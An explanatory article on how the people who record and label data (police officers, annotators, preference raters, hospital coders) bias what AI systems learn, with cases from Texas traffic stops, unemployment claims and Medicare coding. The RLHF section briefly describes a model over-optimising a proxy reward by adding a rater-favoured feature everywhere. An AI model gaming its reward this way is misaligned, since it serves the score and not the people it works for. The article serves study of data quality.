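# How the people who record and label data distort what AI learns

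## Who produces the records and labels that AI learns from

In most machine learning, a developer gathers many cases, each with an answer attached, and adjusts a model until its outputs come close to those answers. The model then supplies answers for new cases. In many systems, people wrote the answers used for training. A recorder is any person whose entry, label or rating later serves as training data.

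Some recorders are frontline workers, such as police officers, nurses and benefit clerks. They write administrative records, which an organisation keeps to run itself and somebody later reuses to train AI. Annotators are paid to label text, images or other items. Preference raters compare two or more answers from an AI system and say which is better. All three groups make some systematic mistakes, because their incentives, available time and shared habits bias their entries in particular directions. A model trained to match those entries tends to learn these biases along with the facts.

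### From the person to the trained model

After pulling over a car, a police officer fills in a form recording the time and place, the reason for the stop, the driver's details, whether a search followed and what it found. The officer writes this report for a supervisor, and perhaps for a court. Years later, an analyst obtains the forms as a table with one row per stop, picks one column to predict (say, whether a search found drugs) and uses the others as inputs. The officer's entry in the chosen column becomes the label. Training treats any output that differs from this label as an error, even if the officer recorded the wrong result.

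Image labelling starts with a developer who wants to build a model. The developer writes guidelines, hires annotators through a platform or a labelling firm, shows each image to one or more of them and merges their answers. *The Grind for Good Data* (Cha, Oh and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 19 machine learning practitioners and divides this work into six steps with 14 tasks. The practitioners all built datasets somewhat differently, but they agreed that annotators determine the quality of the data, that somebody has to check the results by hand, and that the whole process is repeated. These are practitioners' accounts of their own work, and they don't measure how often the labels are wrong.

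Raters compare answers by reading a conversation and two candidate replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic on which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which had no midpoint for a tie. Before training, the developers kept only which reply the rater chose and which the rater rejected, so a rater who barely leaned one way counted as much as one who was certain.

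Labelers usually work under a contract between a buyer and a vendor, who agree on long written instructions. The vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, delivery takes six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

AI models now supply much of the feedback that people used to give, because AI feedback is far cheaper, but people still provide some of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, refers to workers engaged through data platforms for "preference selection". The technology site dev.ua describes a project at the data firm Snorkel in which freelance developers compare code from two models to tune Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The freelancers do not know which versions they are judging.

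### Random and systematic error

Systematic error pushes records in one direction, while random error, such as a clerk hitting the wrong key or an annotator blinking at the wrong moment, is as likely to go one way as the other. If every record of some quantity equals the truth plus a fixed bias plus a random error, then averaging a hundred records cuts the typical size of the random error to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. Collecting more data therefore gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong by the same amount.

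The same thing happens with labels, where the usual form of averaging is a vote. Suppose three recorders answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p). The chance of a correct majority is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

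When independent, equally accurate recorders choose between two labels, a majority vote is more accurate than a single recorder only if each is right more than half the time. If three recorders are each right 80% of the time, the vote is right 89.6% of the time (51.2% when all three are right plus 38.4% when exactly two are). If each is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35.2% of the time (6.4% plus 28.8%). With five recorders, the figures are 94.2% and 31.7%.

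Few recorders are wrong most of the time overall, but many are wrong most of the time about some particular kind of item. Taking a majority vote can then raise overall accuracy while making the labels for those items worse. If nine items in ten are ordinary ones that each recorder gets right 80% of the time, and the tenth is an unusual one that each gets right 40% of the time, a single recorder is right 76% of the time overall and a majority of three about 84%. On the unusual items, accuracy drops from 40% to 35%, which a developer watching only the overall figure would miss. A blood cell experiment described in a later section found a pattern of this kind with real crowd workers.

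The formula also overstates how much voting helps when recorders are usually right, because it assumes that the three err independently. People who read the same guidelines or learned the job from the same colleague tend to miss the same items. If three recorders who are each 80% accurate always erred together, their majority vote would still be 80% accurate. Researchers can estimate each recorder's error rate from the pattern of agreement, but agreement is poor evidence of accuracy when all the recorders make the same mistakes.

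### Incentive, workload and convention

Three pressures cause most of the distortion in records and labels. Incentive is what a recorder gains or risks by writing one thing rather than another. Workload is how much time and effort the recorder can give each entry. Convention is the shared habits and rules that determine what an entry means to the people who make it. These pressures often act together, and most datasets don't contain enough evidence to separate their effects.

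In India's public services, the first two occur in the same offices. Ganesh Rao and Parul Agarwal of the Centre for Effective Governance of Indian States, writing for the development journal IDR, compared frontline records with independent measurements. In one state, the share of correct answers that government teachers recorded for pupils' standardised tests was on average 39 percentage points higher in mathematics and 34 points higher in language than independent re-testing found. In several states and territories, the recorded share of high-risk pregnancies was 35 to 45 points lower than survey estimates. The test results were recorded too high and the high-risk pregnancies too low, and both errors make the service look better than it is.

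These workers have an incentive to misreport because they report on their own performance, and a bad entry brings a reprimand or more work. A worker at an anganwadi, a village centre for child care and nutrition, who records a child as malnourished takes on extra duties for that child. In one state, more than a third of the recorded growth measurements for under-fives were within a kilogram above the threshold for those duties. A kilogram is a wide range for a toddler's weight, and accurate measurements would also put many children in it, so the pattern is only suggestive. Frontline staff have also admitted to misreporting, though Rao and Agarwal themselves call that evidence anecdotal.

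Workload also distorts these entries, because tired people guess. The average anganwadi worker spends about a fifth of the working day copying data into paper registers and phone apps. A typical supervisor has 26 centres to cover and visits each about once a quarter. Weighing a baby properly also takes training and equipment that many staff lack. The re-tests show that the school records are biased, and by how much, but not how much of the 39 points is due to fear, haste or lack of skill.

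### Records with impossible birth dates

Conventions are harder to spot, because a record that follows one can be exactly what the people who made it intended and still mislead anyone who doesn't know the convention. A clear example comes from unemployment insurance in the United States, which the states run under federal oversight.

During the pandemic, criminals filed large numbers of unemployment claims under stolen identities. The fraud sat in state files under the victims' Social Security numbers and could block their real claims later. In April 2021, Suzan Levine of the Labor Department sent states a guidance letter, *Identity Verification for Unemployment Insurance (UI) Claims* (Levine, 2021), which gave them the option of creating a separate "pseudo claim" record. Once a state had determined that a claim was fraudulent, it could move all the impostor's details to this record, clearing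 the victim's number and preserving the data for later analysis. The letter did not tell states what to put in the birth date field.

At least one state entered false birth dates that its staff thought nobody would mistake for real, but the department's own inspector general did. In September 2023 the audit memorandum *ETA Needs to Incorporate Data Analytics Capability to Improve Oversight* (Hantz, 2023) flagged $66.5 million in payments to people aged 100 or older as potential fraud. It reported that Michigan had paid benefits to more than 58% of its centenarians, compared with an average of 1.2% in the 46 states that did not stand out. The employment agency replied in *Response to Draft Alert Memorandum* (Parton, 2023) that the state had deliberately entered much older birth dates so that staff could recognise known frauds, and that by its account about 90% of the records in question were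 of this kind. Hantz answered that the agency had supplied no evidence for the 90%. Even if the figure was right, the remaining claims still came to 5.9% of Michigan's centenarians, nearly five times the average in those 46 states.

On April 9, 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then led, made the misreading public on a larger scale when it announced its findings from unemployment claims since 2020. *Elon Musk's DOGE is claiming victory after uncovering $382 million in unemployment fraud* (Sedensky, 2025) gives DOGE's figures as 24,500 claimants over the age of 115 with $59 million in benefits, 28,000 aged between one and five with $254 million, and 9,700 with birth dates more than 15 years in the future with $69 million. Musk told followers that their taxes had paid claims for "fake people born in the future".

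Former Labor Department officials recognised the markers and told Bloomberg Law that states would add a future birth date or some other flag to a pseudo claim. They said the sums probably represented real fraud that the states had already caught (*DOGE Overhypes Unemployment Audit Result, Ex-Labor Officials Say*, 2025). The department stood by the announcement. DOGE did not say whether its list overlapped with known cases, so the evidence for an overlap is the officials' knowledge of the system and the 2023 exchange, which concerned only old birth dates in one state. There is less documentary evidence of an overlap for the claims attributed to toddlers, which account for two thirds of the money.

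In this case people misread the records, and no trained model was involved. But a fraud detector trained on the same files would learn that an impossible birth date predicts fraud almost perfectly, because staff entered such dates only after establishing the fraud. The rule would catch no impostors on new claims, because they would have given the victim's true date of birth.

Liu and boyd (2026), in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"*, treat the pseudo claims as normal office practice, based on fieldwork in neighbourhood committees in a northern Chinese city and at the US Census Bureau. Officials in both places cared more about what a record did for the organisation than about whether it was accurate, and Liu and boyd conclude that calling such records false misses their purpose. This is a persuasive account of why the records exist, but it doesn't help a developer who receives the records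 without knowing their purpose. For example, a birth date of 1890 was correct by the state's convention but became an error when somebody read it by a different convention.

### How ratings become a score

Administrative records and image labels usually enter training directly, as the answers a model has to reproduce. Comparisons between chatbot answers are used indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert describes it, developers first tune a language model on worked examples until it answers questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the first model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring kinds of answers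 more likely.

Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden strength and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference between strengths. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the logistic function. It equals one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then d = 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters.

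Training fits the reward model's scores to the raters' choices by minimizing the total penalty over the whole dataset. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. If many raters compare the same pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B, so 73 votes against 27 give a gap of about 1, as in the example.

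If raters make random mistakes that flip one choice in ten, the 73% falls to about 68% and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.78, but A still leads. A shared bias can create a gap between two answers of equal merit. If an irrelevant feature of one answer draws 60% of the votes, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, in favour of the answer with that feature. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would measure this gap more precisely but would not remove it.

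The last stage, reinforcement learning, can amplify the raters' preference for a feature. A model that copied the raters' choices would show the feature about as often as they favoured it, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest. If the feature reliably adds 0.41 to the score, the model can easily raise its score by adding it everywhere. Lambert calls the reward a proxy and treats over-optimisation as a standing hazard of the method. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they began with. A bias in the ratings can shrink, persist or grow on its way into a model's outputs, and the extent of this propagation has to be measured case by case.

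### What counts as a recorder's error

A trained model can go wrong even when every recorder did the job properly. Suppose an analyst wants to know which drivers carry drugs but trains a model to predict which drivers officers searched. Even if every form is accurate, the model will learn whom officers choose to search. Better forms would not fix this, because the fault is the developer's poor choice of what to predict. A recorder's error, by contrast, stays in the data whichever model the analyst builds on that column. The two problems are easy to confuse in practice because both produce a model that gives confident but wrong answers about the world.

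Honest disagreement between raters is harder to classify. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply briskly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other begins with sympathy and suggests a single practice run. Two sensible raters could choose differently without either making a mistake. Liu and boyd similarly argue that an official statistic such as gross domestic product depends on contested categories, and that nothing exists outside those categories for the figure to match.

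The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish raters who are unsure from raters who disagree. A 60–40 split produces the same reward gap of 0.41 whether every rater was wavering or 60% firmly preferred one response and 40% the other. In the second case, the reward model learns the majority's strong preference as a mild one, and reinforcement learning then trains the AI to follow it for everyone. Lambert lists as an open problem whether to treat disagreement between raters as noise or signal.

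Calling a rating an error requires a standard other than the majority's opinion. That standard may be a checkable fact in the answers, what the same rater would choose given more time, or the instructions the rater agreed to follow. Without such a standard, a skew in the ratings may simply reflect the raters' preferences, and the remaining question is whether the raters resemble the people who will use the model.

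What a model learns from the people who record and label its data also depends on how it is trained. A predictor trained on stop reports learns to predict one column of those reports, so a distortion in that column distorts its predictions. A model trained on ratings learns a general standard for judging answers and applies it to prompts that no rater ever saw. Lambert reports that RLHF carries over to new subjects far better than tuning on worked examples does. That is much of its appeal, but it also means that a habit raters showed while comparing travel tips can surface in medical advice. Such standards can fairly be called "learned values" if the term describes what the model does and leaves open whether anything in the model amounts to caring. They are difficult to check from outside because the companies that buy the comparisons rarely publish the instructions they gave the raters,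 so outsiders cannot compare a model's behavior with what its raters were told to reward.

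## Texas troopers who recorded Hispanic drivers as white

Texas law requires police officers to record the race or ethnicity of every driver they warn, ticket or arrest at a traffic stop. The law aims to prevent racial profiling, so troopers fill in records that could count against them. In November 2015 the Austin television station KXAN reported that state troopers were entering large numbers of Hispanic drivers as white. The economist Elizabeth Luh later looked for evidence that some troopers did this on purpose, to hide searches of Hispanic drivers that had found nothing.

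### What the station found

KXAN obtained more than 16 million traffic citation records, going back to 2010, from the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), which runs the highway patrol. KXAN's *Texas troopers ticketing Hispanic drivers as white* (2015) lists the most common surnames among drivers whom troopers recorded as white. Smith came first, followed by Garcia, Martinez, Hernandez, Gonzalez and Rodriguez. Over five years, troopers recorded more than 1.9 million drivers with traditionally Hispanic names as white, and about 1.6 million drivers as Hispanic.

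A surname doesn't establish a person's ethnicity, so the reporters also checked individual cases. In *Finding Errors in Texas Data*, KXAN reporter Brian Collister says they obtained about 150 of the original tickets, to rule out typing errors in the database, and about 50 dashcam videos, to see what the troopers had seen. In one video, a driver speaks Spanish to the trooper and says he is from Mexico. The trooper, who is Hispanic and also speaks Spanish, entered him as white. Other troopers recorded a man from Taiwan and a black man as white. The checks prove that the errors were real, but they don't show how many of the 1.9 million entries were wrong. Collister later gave the total number of entries as about 1.6 million.

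The department blamed its software and the racial categories. It told KXAN in writing that the in-car computer filled in the race field automatically and left the trooper to correct it. The computer used licence data that had passed through police databases, which have five codes for race and none for Hispanic because they treat it as an ethnicity. Drivers who had put Hispanic on a licence application came through as "unknown" or "other". Many drivers had never been offered that option, because the application form did not list it until 2013 and a licence usually lasts six years.

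This plausibly explains how a wrong entry got onto the screen, but not why a trooper looking at the driver left it there. State law lists Hispanic alongside Caucasian, so the difference between race and ethnicity didn't matter on this form. The department's director, Steven McCraw, also acknowledged that troopers knew about the computer's limits and had training in recording race themselves.

The Texas Tribune reported that McCraw called the licence data "problematic" at a legislative hearing on 18 November 2015 and proposed that troopers ask drivers for their race. He gave that order, then withdrew it about a month later. According to Collister, McCraw's new instruction was to enter the race the trooper believed the driver to be, and to let the driver confirm or dispute the entry when signing the ticket. KXAN (2017) reported that the share of people with Hispanic surnames among drivers ticketed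 as white fell from as much as 18% in the four years before the investigation to 4% in 2016.

### The hit-rate test

A trooper's hit rate is the share of searches that find contraband, such as drugs. Comparing hit rates between racial groups is a common test for bias. If a trooper searches Hispanic drivers on weaker suspicion than other drivers, a larger share of those searches will find no contraband. A lower hit rate for Hispanic drivers therefore counts as evidence of bias against them.

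The test can mislead even when the records are perfect, because a hit rate is an average over all the drivers searched, while the threshold for a search determines only how suspicious the least suspicious of them are. Suppose a trooper searches anyone with at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband, whatever their race. If half the white drivers searched have a 20% chance and half have a 60% chance, the hit rate for white drivers is 40%. If every Hispanic driver searched has a 20% chance, their hit rate is 20%, although the trooper applied the same threshold to both groups. Feigenberg and Miller (2020), who studied searches by the Texas highway patrol, call this the "inframarginality problem".

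Misrecorded race creates a separate problem because it can distort the success rates of searches. In a hypothetical example, a trooper searches 100 Hispanic drivers and 100 white drivers, and 25 of the searches of Hispanic drivers and 30 of the searches of white drivers succeed. The trooper then records 20 of the Hispanic drivers from failed searches as white. The recorded success rate becomes 31% for Hispanic drivers (25 of 80) and 25% for white drivers (30 of 120), which reverses the true order.

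| | Hispanic drivers | White drivers |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 25 of 100 searches succeed (25%) | 30 of 100 searches succeed (30%) |
| What the records show | 25 of 80 searches succeed (31.25%) | 30 of 120 searches succeed (25%) |

The ranking reverses even though the trooper has not invented or deleted any searches. A supervisor who applied the test to these records would suspect bias against white drivers.

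### Comparing failed searches with successful ones

Luh (2022), in *Not so black and white*, turns this incentive into a model. Each search has a cost to the trooper, on a scale where finding contraband is worth 1, and the trooper searches when the chance of success is at least as large as the cost. Call the cost c_H for a Hispanic driver and c_W for a white one. A trooper is biased against Hispanic drivers if c_H is lower than c_W, which means that a wasted search of a Hispanic driver bothers the trooper less. Misrecording race carries a further cost m, the risk of getting caught. It pays only if

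c_H + m ≤ c_W.

The two search costs are equal for an unbiased trooper, who therefore gains nothing by misrecording a driver's race. Luh also assumes that m exceeds 1 when the search succeeds, because the case may then reach a court, where a judge or lawyer could notice the wrong entry. So in the model, only biased troopers misrecord race on purpose, and only after failed searches. Honest mistakes should be equally common whatever the search finds. If wrong entries are more common after failed searches, Luh treats the excess as a measure of bias.

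Luh had records of nearly 12 million stops and 218,813 searches from 2010 to November 2015, with each driver's name and home address but not their true race. She counted a driver as Hispanic if at least 90% of people with the driver's surname in census data were Hispanic and more than 75% of residents in the driver's postal area were Hispanic. She also counted drivers who had such a surname and an address in a Spanish-speaking country. For all other drivers, she kept the race the trooper had entered.

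Luh classed the drivers in 48,780 searches as Hispanic. The trooper's entry disagreed with her classification in about 26% of the successful searches, and 2.3 percentage points more often in the failed ones (with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 to 4 points). She found no such difference in 37,989 searches of black drivers, and the 1,454 searches of Asian drivers were too few to give a clear answer.

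Even if Luh is right about the motive, deliberate concealment accounts for only a small part of the misrecording that KXAN exposed. At her estimated hit rate of 24.7%, about 36,700 of the 48,780 searches failed, and the 2.3% difference amounts to roughly 830 of those searches in almost six years. Her figures imply about 13,400 mismatches altogether, so about 94% of them would have occurred whatever the search found.

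For the force as a whole, the hit-rate test would have pointed to bias against Hispanic drivers with either the troopers' entries or Luh's estimates of race. Going by the troopers' entries, 27.7% of searches of Hispanic drivers succeeded, compared with 38.1% of searches of white drivers. With Luh's estimates, the rates are 24.7% and 40.2%, which widens the gap from about 10 points to more than 15.

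Luh's abstract gives a more dramatic figure, a 17% increase in the success rate of searches of Hispanic drivers. It applies to the quarter of troopers with the highest bias estimates, whose recorded success rate for those searches was about 6 percentage points higher than she would otherwise expect, against an average of 34%. Part of that increase follows from how she ranked the troopers, which was by how much more often they recorded the wrong race for Hispanic drivers after failed searches than after successful ones. Recording failed searches under another race raises the Hispanic success rate whether a trooper does it deliberately or by chance.

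Chance matters here because most troopers search few Hispanic drivers. The average standard error of a trooper's bias estimate, a measure of its typical random error, is about 50 points, while the standard deviation of the estimates is only 28. Troopers in the lowest quarter of estimates appear to have misrecorded their successful searches more often than their failed ones, by 29 points on average. Under the model, they have no reason to do that, but random noise would produce it. The records can support a conclusion about the force, but they contain too few searches per trooper to identify individual offenders.

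In earlier drafts of *Not So Black and White*, Luh estimated that troopers had masked the driver's race in 24% of 130,240 searches (Luh, 2019) and that over 30% of troopers were involved (Luh, 2020). The 2022 abstract gives neither number. Luh's web page, *Research*, still lists the study among her working papers and marks it "R&R", meaning a journal has asked for a revised version.

### Innocent explanations

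Some drivers' race is hard to judge by appearance. Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, studied 805,443 drivers whom state police in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once, and found that officers had recorded 9% of them as different races at different stops. For Texas they used only records from 2016, to avoid the period when troopers were suspected of deliberately misrecording race, and the share there was still 5%. Honest officers evidently disagree fairly often about the same driver's race.

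Ambiguity and confusing categories would explain a high rate of error, but Luh's argument depends on the difference in errors between failed and successful searches. An innocent cause would have to produce more errors when a trooper finds nothing, and workload could do this. When a search turns up drugs, the trooper usually has an arrest to make, more paperwork to fill in and more time with the driver, and so more chances to notice that the computer has filled in "white". After a failed search, the trooper may just finish the ticket and leave. Gera and Pierson tested a related possibility, that longer stops change how an officer sees a driver, but only in Arizona, because the other two states they studied don't record how long a stop lasts. Luh controls for the time and county of the stop and the type and age of the vehicle, but not for the length of the stop.

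Luh's way of estimating race could also create the pattern by itself. It counts everyone whom a trooper recorded as Hispanic, but it counts a driver recorded as white as Hispanic only if they have a strongly Hispanic surname and, usually, live in a strongly Hispanic neighbourhood. If searches of people from those neighbourhoods fail more often than searches of other Hispanic drivers, failed searches will show more mismatches between recorded and estimated race even if no trooper lied. Luh compares stops within the same county and gets similar results with looser thresholds, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

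It is also unclear how much a trooper stood to gain. Luh points out that the department published search results by race every year, so troopers probably knew that people were watching hit rates, but those results were totals for the whole force. The department began reviewing individual troopers' stops only in September 2016, after a newspaper found that troopers were 33% more likely to search Hispanic drivers than white drivers (Insurance Journal, 2016). Luh finds that before 2015 the troopers with high bias estimates did no worse in pay or promotion than their colleagues. She takes this as a sign that the concealment worked, but the result would look the same if nobody had been checking.

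Police in Louisiana have also misrecorded Hispanic drivers. ProPublica and two public radio stations examined more than 73,000 traffic tickets that sheriff's deputies wrote in Jefferson Parish between 2015 and September 2020. Deputies had marked only six drivers as Hispanic, though 18% of the parish's residents are Hispanic. The state police wrote almost 80,000 tickets in the parish and marked no drivers as Hispanic, which a spokesperson attributed to national crime database standards that don't include Hispanic as a race. Numbers this low suggest an agency-wide convention rather than concealment by individual officers. Such a convention can still suit an agency that doesn't want outsiders to study its stops. Alex del Carmen, a specialist in racial profiling, told the reporters that he found it "inconceivable" that deputies did this without some intention, though he conceded that intent is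 hard to prove.

Gera and Pierson provide better evidence of bias in the searches themselves, because their test does not assume that anyone lied. They took 54,170 drivers whom officers had recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another, and compared each driver's stops. Officers were 0.4 percentage points more likely to search the same driver when they recorded the driver as Hispanic, a large difference given that they search only 1.7% of drivers overall. The result held when Gera and Pierson compared stops by the same officer. They argue that it would also be a form of bias if officers decided to search first and settled on the driver's race afterwards.

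### What a model would learn from these records

Suppose a developer trained a model on the Texas records to predict whether a search would find contraband, with the driver's race as one of the inputs. With the worked example's figures, the model would learn a success rate of 31% for Hispanic drivers and 25% for white drivers, when the true rates are 25% and 30%. If police used it to choose whom to search, it would direct them towards Hispanic drivers, so troopers' attempts to hide excessive searches of Hispanic drivers would lead to more such searches. With the actual Texas figures, the model would overestimate the success rate by only about 3 percentage points for Hispanic drivers and underestimate it by about 2 for white drivers, and it would still rank the two groups correctly.

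Dropping race from the inputs would remove this error, because the label (whether the search found anything) is correct in every record. But anyone who later tested the model for bias would still have to sort drivers by the same faulty race column. All of this is inferred from Luh's tables. She did not train a model on the records, so nobody has measured how much the error would affect a model's outputs.

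The law article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the makers of commercial predictive policing systems, which direct police patrols, claim to exclude race from the data. If they do, a wrong entry in the race field would never reach the model directly. These systems have a problem with the location of crimes instead. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which discusses PredPol, the best-known system, separates incidents that the public reports from incidents that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they go, so discovered incidents are partly a record of earlier patrols. Earthquake prediction doesn't have this problem because seismographs are everywhere.

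A model trained on discovered incidents can lock in a small initial difference. If two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but one has 11 recorded offences and the other has 10, the model sends the only patrol to the district with 11. The patrol discovers one offence a day there, so after 100 days the records stand at 111 and 10, and the model's prediction looks more accurate than before. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) analyses this process and describes an experiment by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who simulated the use of PredPol in Oakland, California. They ran it on police records of drug crime and compared the results with a synthetic population of likely drug users, built from public health data. According to *FairSense* (2025), the simulated patrols concentrated on minority neighbourhoods.

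The direction of the bias depends on the city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran several systems on data from Baltimore and also found that feedback concentrated police in a few places. However, the bias was not specifically against black neighbourhoods. In its simulations, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than the older practice of sending officers to known hotspots, although its bias grew faster in most scenarios.

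These results come from simulations, which are hard to avoid because predictions can't be checked against offences that nobody recorded. They show that distorted records can mislead a model of this type, but they don't measure what happened in a city that used one. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) adds that most such systems are proprietary, so outsiders could not tell whether any of them trained on arrests. The feedback loop would be much weaker in a system that relied on burglaries reported by householders, and adding reports from the public weakened it in the theoretical work that the review describes. Another remedy is to adjust arrest counts for the amount of policing in each area, but this requires knowing how many more arrests an extra patrol produces when the amount of crime stays the same. Police records alone rarely show this.

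## Hospital diagnosis codes shaped by payment

An American hospital can gain thousands of dollars by recording a more serious diagnosis, whereas a Texas trooper gained little or nothing by recording the wrong race. The hospital gains because many insurers base their payments on the diagnoses on the bill. Researchers and AI developers later use the same diagnosis codes to identify which patients had which disease.

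### From the chart to the payment

During a hospital stay, doctors and nurses enter test results, treatments and diagnoses in the patient's chart, and a doctor writes a summary at the end. Coding staff then translate these notes into standard codes. *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016) describes the rules these coders follow. The chart must support every secondary diagnosis on the bill, so to add diabetes, a coder generally needs a test result in the diabetic range or an earlier record of the disease. If the chart is unclear, the coder can ask the doctor to clarify it. A program called a grouper then assigns the stay to the best-paid group that the codes allow.

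Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals a flat sum for most stays:

payment = the hospital's base rate × the weight of the payment group.

The base rate depends on local costs, and the weight reflects the average resources that hospitals use to treat Medicare patients in that group. Most conditions have two or three groups, and the patient's secondary diagnoses determine which one applies. Suppose a hospital has a base rate of $6,000 and treats a patient for heart failure. If a secondary diagnosis of pneumonia raises the weight from 1.0 to 1.5, the hospital receives $9,000 instead of $6,000. Patients with complications cost more to treat on average, but the hospital receives the higher payment whether or not this patient needed extra care.

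### Upcoding and fuller documentation

Upcoding, in the narrow sense, means billing for a more severe illness than the patient had. Gowrisankaran and colleagues retell a story from a 2005 study in which coding staff asked a young doctor to change "urinary tract infection" to "septicemia", a life-threatening blood infection, because the hospital needed the money. Medicare now demands much stricter proof, and a coder who tried this would risk severe penalties.

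A hospital can also earn more by recording real illnesses that it used to leave out. Busy doctors often omit long-standing conditions, according to *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025). Adding them raises the bill and makes the record more accurate.

Upcoding and fuller records both raise revenue, so they are hard to tell apart. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found a case where fuller records cost hospitals money. In late 2008 Medicare began to penalise hospitals for certain preventable complications, such as infections from urinary catheters. Hospitals with electronic records responded by reporting more of these complications. They may have feared that an audit would catch omissions, but a hospital that cared only about its next payment would have reported fewer. Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that after Medicare tightened its rules in 2007, the effort of documenting illness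 mattered more than upcoding. Before then, hospitals used the top payment groups more when those groups paid more, which is consistent with upcoding.

### The rise in severe codes from 2011 to 2019

Some economists use "upcoding" for any systematic shift towards more severe codes, whether or not the codes are accurate. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*. They studied 37.9 million hospital stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin. Stays at the highest severity level for their condition rose from 17.2 per 1,000 residents in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019, a 41% increase. The average stay remained about 4.9 days.

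Some of this increase could have come from changes in the patients. To estimate how much, Crespin and colleagues fitted a regression for each condition to the 2011 stays, predicting the chance of a top-severity code from the patient's age, sex, race, insurer and health before admission, the length of the stay, and the hospital. They then applied these regressions to patients from later years to estimate how many top-severity stays there would have been if hospitals had kept coding similar patients the same way. The estimate for 2019 was 19.4 per 1,000 residents, 13% more than in 2011. The remaining 4.8 per 1,000, about two thirds of the increase, is their estimate of upcoding in the broad sense.

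The United States switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, ICD-10, in October 2015, so Crespin and colleagues fitted a second formula to the 2016 stays. To connect the two parts of the calculation, they assumed that upcoding had not changed between 2015 and 2016.

They call their estimate an upper bound, because patients may have become sicker in ways that discharge data don't show. But the estimate could also be too low, because their measure of how sick patients were before admission comes from diagnosis codes too. That measure rose by 14% between 2011 and 2015 and by 19% between 2016 and 2019. If hospitals had only begun to record old conditions more fully, the formula would have counted this as worse health and predicted too many severe stays. The true effect of coding could then be larger than two thirds.

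The share of heart failure stays coded as a sudden worsening of a particular type of chronic heart failure rose from 2.7% in 2016 to 20.6% in 2019. Patients' conditions are unlikely to have changed that much in three years. New federal guidance issued for 2017 had explained how to record the type of heart failure, and hospitals had a financial reason to follow it.

Crespin and colleagues link the overall shift to $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare. They also cite an estimate that Medicare's own checks found about $650 million a year in fraudulent hospital upcoding. Checks can miss fraud, but the gap suggests that most of the shift came from practices the rules allow.

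### Patients with a hernia code and no hernia

Many diagnosis codes can be wrong even when nobody earns more from the error. Zelicha, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for error when relying on administrative data*, searched the records of 1.36 million patients at the University of California, Los Angeles health system. Primary care doctors had coded a hernia as the main diagnosis for 41,703 of them, and 28,555 of those patients had an abdominal scan on file. Radiologists' reports confirmed a hernia in only 10,234 (36%) of the patients with scans.

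The likely reason is that clinicians habitually code the problem they are investigating. A doctor who sends a patient with groin pain for a scan may code the visit as "hernia", and the code stays in the record after the scan rules a hernia out. Zelicha and colleagues call this explanation probable but did not test it. Payment is a less likely cause. Dai and colleagues explain that, under the traditional system, clinicians' fees for visits depend on the level of the visit, which reflects its complexity or length. Writing "hernia" instead of "groin pain" would usually bring in little or no extra money.

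The 36% probably understates the code's accuracy across all patients. Doctors can feel many hernias by hand and are more likely to order a scan when they are unsure. A radiologist looking for something else may also leave a small hernia out of the report. But even if all 13,148 patients without a scan had a hernia, and the scan reports were correct, the code would be right for only 56% of the patients given it.

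### When AI began to write the notes

Until recently, clinicians wrote the notes that coders worked from. AI scribes now record conversations with patients and draft the notes, which clinicians are supposed to check. Other AI tools read the whole record and suggest billing codes, or assign them without a human coder. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

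Vendors first sold AI scribes as a way to save doctors time, and now also advertise higher revenue. Dai and colleagues cite the scribe company Abridge, which reports that doctors at Riverside Health in Virginia billed 11% more work after adopting its product and recorded 14% more diagnoses per visit that count towards risk-based payments. Abridge profits from such results, and the figures don't show whether the extra diagnoses were correct.

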